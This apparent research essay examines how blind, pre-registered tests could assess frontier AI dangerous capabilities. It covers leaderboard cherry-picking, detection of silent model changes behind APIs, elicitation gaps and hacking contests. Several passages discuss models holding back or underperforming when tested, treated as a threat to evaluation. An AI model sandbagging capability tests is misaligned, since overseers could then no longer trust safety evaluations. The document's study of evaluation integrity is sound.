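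The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside it.

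Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. A company also has legitimate secrets, including flaws in its security. And OpenAI had not kept METR from reporting in public. METR released a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident in late August, about a month before news of the dismissals.

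Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions, and the evaluator might not notice what they leave out. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a single liaison to coordinate each evaluation, mainly to save time. A liaison would make it clearer who may say what, but would also let the company filter everything the evaluator hears. A written agreement made before the test would limit the company's discretion by listing the subjects staff may discuss and protecting those who keep to them.

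## Frozen entries and rules fixed in advance

If a developer runs a test many times and submits only one score, even a careful independent assessor cannot correct for the selection, because the assessor sees only that score. Premise 3 of the proposal is that frozen entries and rules fixed in advance remove this kind of selective reporting. The best evidence, from a popular ranking of chatbots, supports the premise, provided that entrants cannot withdraw results they dislike and that the frozen model is the one people later use.

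### How choice inflates a score

A language model's score depends partly on how the tester words the prompt, whether the prompt includes worked examples, how much randomness is allowed in the answers, and what counts as correct. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites research in which just reordering the examples in a prompt changed a model's performance. A tester with three prompts, three randomness settings and three ways of marking can choose from 27 combinations for a single version of the model.

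Every score includes some luck, and the highest of many scores probably had good luck. Suppose that 27 variants of a model are equally good, and that the test measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. On average, the highest score will be too high by the standard deviation times a number that depends only on how many variants there are. For *n* variants, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives that number as roughly

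(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

For *n* = 27 this comes to 2.0, so the best variant will score about 20 points too high.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries, so a modest limit on the number of variants does not remove it. Trying 27 prompts on the same questions would usually inflate the score less than this, because the errors overlap. A question that happens to suit the model will suit it under most prompts.

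A developer that wants a low score can choose its lowest result in the same way. Suppose a model's true level is 10 points above the score that would trigger safeguards, and the random error is the same. A single test would give a score below the trigger about one time in six. With 27 independent tests, the developer would have a 99% chance of getting at least one such score.

### Twenty-seven private variants

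Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests. Companies advertise their rankings, and small differences matter because many models have similar scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on records of about two million of these contests and on the site's published statistics for 243 models from 42 providers. The published data left out unreleased models, so the researchers collected another 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. The answers identified 64 private models from ten providers. Meta had 27 on the main ranking shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Google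 had ten and Amazon had seven. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 private variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they estimated the benefit in two ways. In a simulation, testing 20 variants of differing quality raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants, which does not fit the paper's appendix.) They also ran an experiment on the live site, entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

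The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of roughly 10, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap between them. But a company free to choose which score to publish would have gained four places by publishing the higher one.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the site. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than models from larger companies.

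### The leaderboard's reply

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in.

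The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck are closer than they appear. Singh and colleagues calculate that the random error after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of 6.34 points. At that level of error, the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's estimate of 11. The 50-point estimate is larger because the simulated variants differed in quality, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that benchmarks are partly meant to identify the better variant.

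The real share of a gain depends on how much the variants differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example from Singh and colleagues, and the random error is 6.34, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of 21. The best of 27 will then score about 42 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 20² / (20² + 6.34²), or 91%, of that gain, so about 38 points are real and 4 are luck.

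LMArena's objection is therefore statistically sound. But "real" here means only that Arena's voters prefer the chosen variant, which the public may never get to use. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta's ranked entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to please human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. In the same statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena promised to add the version that Meta had released for download.

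The site has since tightened its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (27 May 2025) introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) applies a similar label to any model tested anonymously before its release. A company that wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

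New votes are a good remedy because nobody selected the model for its luck with them, but they work slowly if the site adds them to the old ones. A score based on 3,000 votes from before the selection and 2,000 from after it would still contain three-fifths of the original luck. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles.

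### What one frozen entry removes

If a developer must commit to one model before seeing any targets, chance can still raise or lower the model's score, but the developer can't pick whichever model happened to score highest. The expected gain from picking falls from 20 points to zero. It stays at zero even if the developer first tests 27 equally good variants on its own questions and enters the top scorer, because that variant's luck on those questions will not carry over to new ones.

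Random error remains, so the model 10 points above the trigger would still score below it one time in six. Only a longer or more precise test would reduce that risk.

Private practice can also change which model the assessors see. If the variants really differ in ability, the developer can enter the strongest, which is legitimate in an ordinary contest. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it could enter the weakest and release another. The rules would have to require the developer to enter the version it intends to release or, if the concern is use inside the company, the most capable version in use there.

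A developer could also enter several contests and report only the most convenient result. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to a few variants at a time, such as three. Publication matters more than the limit, since even the best of three equal variants scores about 8 points too high, but readers who can see all three scores can allow for that.

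### A sealed exam for language models

In March 2026, Cruz and Aji of MBZUAI combined these rules in a proposal for an "LLM Olympiad". Organisers would keep the problems secret but publish the rules in advance as a "syllabus". It would cover the form of questions and answers, the limits on time and length, the scoring, and what the organisers would release afterwards. In the proposal's example, a question has at most 12,000 characters, an answer has at most 1,000, and the model has 30 seconds.

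The organisers would invite anyone to propose tasks, but people who wrote tasks could not normally enter a model in the same round. A small committee would choose the tasks, check them for ambiguity and overlap with existing material, and seal them under a published hash. Entrants would not know the types of task in advance, which might include logical reasoning or extracting facts from a report. In an ordinary shared task, researchers know the type of problem well in advance and can build a system for it.

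After entrants had frozen their models, the organisers would run every entry with one central program, called a harness. It would fix the choices that each team now makes for itself, such as how many times to run a question and how to handle late answers. Models without tools would compete separately from systems that can search for information. Those systems would send all their searches through the organisers, who would limit and record them.

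The organisers would then publish the tasks, the scoring code and the harness, although some tasks about weapons or cyber attacks would be unsafe to release. Cruz and Aji suggest starting with five to ten tasks of 100 to 500 questions each. On their timetable, a round would take roughly 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing.

The Olympiad has been proposed but not tried. Cruz and Aji offer evidence that contamination and selective reporting are real problems, but acknowledge that this evidence does not test their solution. First Proof's second and third batches come fairly close to a trial, since the organisers ran the systems on sealed questions, but every entrant knew that the task would be to prove a theorem.

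### Models that can change during the test

Cruz and Aji would report results at two levels of assurance. At the higher level, entrants hand over a model with open weights, packaged with the software it needs, and the organisers run it on their own computers. Sculley and colleagues describe Kaggle contests that already work in a similar way, with the site running entrants' code on isolated machines without network access. At the lower level, the developer keeps the model and gives the organisers access through its online service. The developer names a version and promises not to change it during the test.

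That promise is hard to check. The developer may update the model, change the hidden instructions sent with each question, or store the model's weights less precisely to save money. It could also send some questions to a different model, to a search tool or, in principle, to a person. Some of these changes are routine, and the service can keep the same name throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes drift within one named model from the substitution of a different model.

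*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes of this kind, affecting 29 models. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. At the rate the study found, roughly 2% of hosted models would change during a two-week test. The figure may not apply to developers' own services, since 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, and a developer that has promised to freeze a model should change it less often.

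Cruz and Aji suggest asking a few questions twice to detect changes in a model. If the model converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and 0.75% the second, the harness flags the inconsistency without altering the main score. Suppose the organisers repeat 20 questions, and the model always gives the same answer unless it has changed. If a change affects one answer in ten, the chance of noticing it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it affects one answer in a hundred, the chance is 18%. Most models also vary their answers at random, so one mismatch is weak evidence of a change.

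Well-chosen questions make it easier to detect that a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next words, because even a tiny change in the model can change which word is more likely. The method matched others that require access to the model's internal probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only the model's answers.

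A provider that diverts only some questions is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the fact that an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers, whereas diverted questions produce individual answers that look odd for the claimed model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers another method for hosted models with open weights, but organisers of a dangerous-capability test would often lack a trusted copy of a closed model to compare. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites a study by Cai and colleagues, who concluded that software checks alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

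Repeating questions would also fail to reveal a change made before the test began and kept until it ended. It might not reveal a change that affected only dangerous subjects, such as a new filter on questions about viruses, unless some of the repeated questions were about those subjects.

Cruz and Aji concede most of this and reserve their strongest claims for models the organisers run. The most capable models are closed, so the models that most need a dangerous-capability test would get the weaker assurance. A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot could narrow the gap, because both sides approve the code before the test starts.

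### Errors, small samples and training for the exam

A programming error in a central harness can spoil every team's result, and not always equally, whereas an error in a test that one team runs for itself spoils only that team's result. Cruz and Aji mention a flawed school arithmetic test on which Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors. On a corrected version, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. They propose fixing the harness's rules in advance, announcing any error, rerunning every entry after a repair and publishing the code.

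This should work well for models that the organisers run. For hosted models, the second run would no longer be blind, because the developers would already have received the questions. The remedy also depends on somebody noticing the error, and a developer that hopes for a low score is unlikely to report an error that produced one. Organisers could catch some errors by including an older model whose ability they know. Fixed rules can also understate ability without any error, for instance when a 30-second limit stops a model that needed a minute.

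With only five to ten tasks, the choice of tasks may decide the ranking. If a model's true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over five randomly chosen tasks will have a standard error of 6.7 points, however many questions each task contains. With ten tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points. Cruz and Aji propose inviting tasks from many people, requiring a spread of skills and reporting each task separately. Separate scores are the most useful of these remedies for safety decisions, because a capability threshold concerns a particular skill and an average could hide a high score for breaking into computers.

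Entrants will also learn to train for the contest. Arena's questions come from the public and change constantly, yet 7.3% of the December 2024 questions that Singh and colleagues examined reappeared word for word the next month. The researchers trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult Arena questions. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge had marked the answers to a fixed set of questions, so the size of the effect on Arena's own ranking is unknown. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can improve at a contest's usual questions without improving more generally.

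Cruz and Aji's answer is to keep the task types secret, widen the range of tasks each year and hold some questions in reserve. The tasks would probably surprise entrants most in the first round, and less in later rounds as entrants studied the published tasks. Less can be kept secret in a test of dangerous capabilities, since everyone would know that a cyber security contest involves breaking into computers. Training a model to do well would also matter less there, because a model that has practised breaking into realistic targets has become more dangerous. The greater worry is that a developer could use the known format to train a model to do badly.

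## What a low score proves

CASP's organisers mainly have to guard against results that overstate how well a method works. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is a result that understates what the model can do, because a high score can bring the developer delays and expense. Secret targets and outside assessors do little to prevent this, since a model can fail a secret problem because nobody tried hard enough to make it succeed.

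### From failure to inability

Suppose a model fails every target in a blind test. An assessor who concludes that it lacks the capability is assuming four things:

1. **Full effort.** The people running the model wanted it to succeed, and the model did not hold back.
2. **Good elicitation.** The prompts, tools and computing time drew out at least as much as an attacker could.
3. **Enough targets.** A model with the capability would have been very unlikely to fail them all by chance.
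4. **Representative targets.** A model that cannot solve these problems cannot do the harmful thing they stand for.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists similar assumptions and states the last one strictly, requiring that success at the test task be necessary for success at the dangerous one. Developers rely on this assumption when they test for bottlenecks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such a test can establish that risk is low by showing that a key obstacle would remain even if the developer shared the model widely. The argument fails if attackers can get around the obstacle, and whether they can is a different question in cyber security than in biology.

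How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse by people, testers only have to do better than the attackers, and the developer can give them advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the worry is a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart think testers must get close to the model's true limit, and they knew of no way to justify claiming that testers had done so. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate. This rule would be severe, because they also think developers cannot currently justify many of those assumptions.

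A success needs much less supporting evidence than a failure. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one correction by a person. That single trial was enough to warn Apple that automated submissions were coming, whereas Apple would have learned almost nothing if the agent had failed.

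### Incentives in both directions

Developers also have a reason to want high scores, because they sell their models on strong results. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* points out that this was ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, so a developer that lowered its model's hacking scores by holding it back at programming in general would lose customers.

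A score is more likely to understate a model's capabilities when the test is narrow and affects only a safety decision. An honest developer with a limited budget can reasonably stop improving its prompts once the score is comfortably below the trigger, though it would probably have kept going if it had hoped for a high score. Models may also underperform when they can tell they are being tested.

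OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, even though the announcement obliged it to restrict its own work. This is some evidence against a general bias towards low scores, but outsiders cannot see unfavourable results that developers do not report. Comparing a model's advertised coding scores with its results on dangerous tasks is a partial check. If a model leads at coding but does badly at finding security flaws, the gap needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one.

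### How far scores rise with more effort

Early tests of hacking ability often missed most of what a model could do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives several examples. Meta originally reported 5% success at one common kind of attack on a program's memory in its CyberSecEval 2 test. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, raised this to 100% by making simple changes to the software around the model. On another test, the best reported score for GPT-4o was 40% until a different team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks' work.

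Computing time can matter as much as tools. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual. The agents could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of memory, and could submit an answer again if they were unsure of it. On five tests outside cyber security, the average gains over the usual budget were:

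| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

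The programming tests already had generous budgets, so a small increase made hardly any difference. HealthBench is the exception, since its budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

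Allowing resubmission raised scores on all five tests by 6 to 17 points. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, and most scores fell when they counted only the first or last answer. Counting any right answer is probably the fair rule for a break-in, because an attacker can usually tell which try worked.

The scores of all ten models that took a set of 71 short hacking problems were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI also calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models it rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. An agent needs thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit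 therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the elaborate attacks that worry governments most.

In earlier work with the security company Irregular, the institute found that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would bring the score to about 35%. The trend has to level off eventually, as it did for two of five models on one simulated network. But a run of up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, so a serious attacker could afford many runs.

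A model's capability is its highest true success rate across all the combinations of prompts, tools and computing time an attacker could use. A test procedure uses only one of these combinations, so the model's true success rate in the test is a lower bound on its capability, which may be much higher. Fixing the rules in advance makes scores comparable between models, but it doesn't bring the bound any closer to the model's actual capability.

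Even the comparison can mislead, because newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI found that the time horizons of leading models grew about 60% faster over the past year when it measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI's solution is to test at several budgets and report the whole curve. A curve that has flattened is better evidence of inability than a single low score, although it might rise again with different tools.

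Testers also cannot always tell which part of their effort helped. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent did better on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 when the surrounding software prompted it to stop and report difficulties. The better set-ups also cost more to run. The extra computing may have caused the improvement, or the agents may have used more computing because they got further.

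### Outside teams competing on one model

One remedy is to have outside teams compete for a prize by trying to get the highest score from the same model. The developer may still prefer a low score, but the teams would not. Each team would also bring its own ideas about prompts and tools, so the result would depend less on one group's skill.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran something close to this in March 2025. It organised an AI track at a capture-the-flag contest, in which entrants break into prepared systems or files to find a hidden string of text. The prize money was $7,500, and 403 teams registered, nearly all of them human. Palisade had chosen the 20 problems so that its own agent would solve about half, but four of the seven AI agents each solved 19.

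A larger contest the following week gives better evidence for the remedy. The best AI agent, CAI, solved 20 of 62 problems, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the problems required an agent to work with another machine over a network, which Petrov and Volkov say Palisade's software was not designed to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, the highest reported score would have been five, a quarter of CAI's.

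Hours of preparation were a poor guide to results. CAI's makers had spent about 500 hours on their software and another entrant had spent 17, yet both solved 19 of the 20 problems in the first contest. An organiser could hardly have known in advance which of them to hire.

However, teams entered these contests with complete agents, which could use different models, so a better score could come from a better model or from better elicitation. Nobody appears to have run a public contest in which rival teams work on the same frontier model with its safeguards off, which is the kind of contest needed for a safety decision.

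Recruiting teams may also be hard. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for attacking computer systems and none accepted, though CAI's makers volunteered. Only two AI teams entered the larger contest. People who know the best methods may earn more by keeping them private.

Those who do enter want to look good. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's makers, calls CAI the world's top AI agent for such contests. It reports that CAI ranked 22nd after three hours of the larger contest and finished 859th. Such exaggeration is easy to check because the organisers keep the scores.

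A developer would have good reason not to give dozens of strangers a model that never refuses. The teams could instead develop their software on old targets and hand it to the organisers, who would freeze it and run it with the model on new targets. The highest of many scores would partly reflect luck, so the organisers should run the winning software again on fresh targets. A contest would still only raise the lower bound on the model's capability, and competition among the teams would not stop the model from holding back.

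### How many failures are enough

Now suppose that the effort was genuine and the elicitation good. Let *p* be the model's true success rate on targets of a certain kind. If the targets are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A model with a higher success rate than this would fail every target less than one time in 20.

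| Independent targets, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For large tests the bound is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many targets. One success in 20 raises the bound from 13.9% to 21.6% and shows that the model can sometimes do the task.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so a model that fails on all 100 targets may still be likely to get them into at least one of the next 100 similar systems. If its success rate is at the 3% bound (more exactly, 2.95%), it has a 1 − 0.9705¹⁰⁰ = 95% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. At $10 a run, those tries would cost $1,000.

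Finding 299 new, secret and realistic targets would be much harder than running the tests, since even CASP gathered only 101 in 2024.

The probability that the model is dangerous depends on what the assessor believed before the test, so the bound does not give that probability either. Suppose the assessor initially considers two possibilities equally likely: the model is harmless and always fails, or it is dangerous and succeeds 2.95% of the time. The dangerous model would fail all 100 targets with probability 0.05. After seeing 100 failures, the assessor should put the probability of danger at 0.05 / (1 + 0.05), or 4.8%. If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are worth taking when the probability of danger is above 1%, so even this result would not justify dropping them.

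A low score proves even less if the developer or the model may have held back. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this happened, in which case a dangerous model would fail every target. However many targets the organisers add, a dangerous model will score zero at least 10% of the time, so the probability that a model scoring zero is dangerous cannot fall below 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1%. With 100 targets, that probability is 12.7%. Beyond a certain point, organisers would do better to spend money on making the effort credible than on finding more targets.

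### When targets resemble one another

The formula assumes that failures are independent. Suppose that 100 targets fall into 20 groups of five, and a model that can solve one target in a group can solve all five. The test then has only 20 independent targets, and the bound is 13.9% instead of 3.0%. Five attempts at each of 20 targets also count as 20 targets, not 100.

In one part of the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 41 tasks. The tasks were based on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 never ran code of its choice, which is the usual aim of such an attack. The strongest comparison models did so on an average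 of 20 tasks.

If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on K3's success rate would be 7.0%. But all 41 tasks concern one program, V8. If K3 failed them all because it lacked a single skill, they count as only one target, and the bound is 95%. The right bound is presumably somewhere in between. K3's score of zero does show that it was well behind the strongest models on V8, since they solved about half the tasks. The score is a poor guide to K3's general hacking ability, because K3 also completed the simulated network attack in the headline.

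A zero can also go out of date quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models began to solve some of the tasks within a few months, and that K3 has since solved some too.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a hard case because its developer, Moonshot, tried to make it worse at hacking and then released it for free. Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training, although the company had not intended this. Before the release, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

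*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's own test of the effect. The agent received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with the source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program with its defences switched on. Within three attempts, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores from the same test, 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, of which the four models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. If the test was that size, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much, so the real effect may be larger than Moonshot measured, or close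 to zero.

A score of 81% is not low, and Moonshot did not argue that K3.1 Pro was incapable, only that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so its release would not extend what the most capable attackers could do. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a later outside test dated 8 December, broadly fits that claim. It puts K3.1 Pro level with a closed model from June on three simulated networks. But Anthropic can monitor or withdraw a closed model, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

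Anyone with enough computing power can also train the released weights further. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, and the hacking score rose from 33.3% to 81.0% even without the security material. K3's weights were already public by then, so its score of 33.3% was not an upper limit on what somebody could build from them.

Few attackers could repeat training on that scale. Restoring a narrow set of security material may take much less training, because the released model already programs well and the material Moonshot removed came largely from general training data. The 90.5% version is roughly what a determined user could hope to rebuild, so it is the better guide to the risk of the release. Assessors of an open-weight model should test a version like that, or train the model on the missing material themselves, before the developer publishes the weights.

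## Cyber security, where the design fits best

Premise 5 of the proposal requires a reference answer for danger, and cyber security comes closest to having one. A computer can check whether an entrant crashed a program, read a protected file or took over a machine. It can check a repair by repeating the attack and then running the program's ordinary tests.

New targets are also plentiful. As Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that more than a thousand flaws had been patched in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. By comparison, CASP needed sixteen rounds to gather 1,300 targets. Many of the Linux flaws are probably minor, but organisers could plausibly find enough targets in this field to reach the 299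 independent ones needed to bring an upper bound down to 1%.

### A private flaw and an unpublished structure

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the maintainers, who write a fix and announce it along with the flaw on an agreed date. Until then, the flaw is like an unpublished protein structure in that only a few people know about it, they have good reason to keep quiet, and they would have done the work without any contest.

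But a leak does more harm here than in structure prediction, because it endangers everyone who runs the program instead of spoiling one target. A laboratory also loses little by holding back a structure for eight weeks, while users stay exposed until they have the fix, so a contest must never delay a fix. And an attacker may find the same flaw independently and tell nobody.

The reference answer is also less complete. A protein usually has one measured shape, but a program can contain any number of unknown flaws. An entrant that misses the reported flaw may find a real one that nobody has reported, and assessors cannot say what share of all the flaws it missed. They can roughly estimate the total by comparing entrants. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it found half of all the flaws, the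 program has about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws to make up for the missing list. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits, a security company that won the $3 million second prize, says the scoring rewarded teams for finding a flaw, proving it existed and repairing it correctly, and the rules prohibited human interaction (Trail of Bits, 2025). DARPA scored the semifinal with a public algorithm, verified the results, and required finalists to release their systems (DARPA, 2024).

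The seven finalists searched 54 million lines of code. According to Cybersecurity Dive, each had four hours of cloud computing time.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The percentages for the final depend on how many planted flaws count. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70, which makes the rates 77% and 61%. The higher rates in DARPA's written announcement fit a total of 63, the figure Shapira (2026) gives in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*. The teams found 54 flaws under either total, but the nine-point difference in the share found could matter if a capability threshold lay within that gap. Organisers should publish the list of valid targets along with the score.

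The systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, so they must have had some ability to find natural ones. This helps to answer the worry that they recognise planted flaws by some trace the organisers left behind. ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped to run the contest, reports in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that teams also supplied 11 repairs for real flaws. The maintainers of one program found and fixed a flaw in parallel with the contestants, so independent rediscovery happens.

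DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152. A task could be a proof, a repair, an assessment of a bug report or a combination of these, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw, so one flaw could count as several successful tasks. Total spending was $359,000, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, which is still cheap for finding a serious flaw.

The contest came close to CASP's design because it had new targets, outside judges, public rules and entrants who wanted to win. But it tested complete systems, some of which called several models, and it rewarded defence. A developer deciding whether to release a single model would also need to know whether that model could use software flaws to break in.

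### New problems in live contests

Capture-the-flag contests test attack skills more directly, and their organisers write new problems for each event. Shapira cites the CTFusion evaluation, in which agents solved 14.4% of older, static problems but only 6.3% of live ones. The live problems may have been harder, or the agents may have seen solutions to the old ones. The same doubt applies to Astra, which got a perfect score on ExploitBench but 39% on OpenAI's rebuilt version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

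Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven contests during 2025, five of them of the capture-the-flag kind.

| Contest | Problems solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, for school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs Humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
| PlaidCTF | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier | 0 | Not given |

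The zeros are weaker evidence of Claude's limits than they appear, since about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. Claude also failed for incidental reasons in Anthropic's other two entries, which were in contests where teams defend a network against human attackers. In one, it never managed to log on to a server that showed every visitor an animated aquarium, because the animation filled its working memory and it lost track of its task. In the other, the researchers had accidentally given it an outdated tool.

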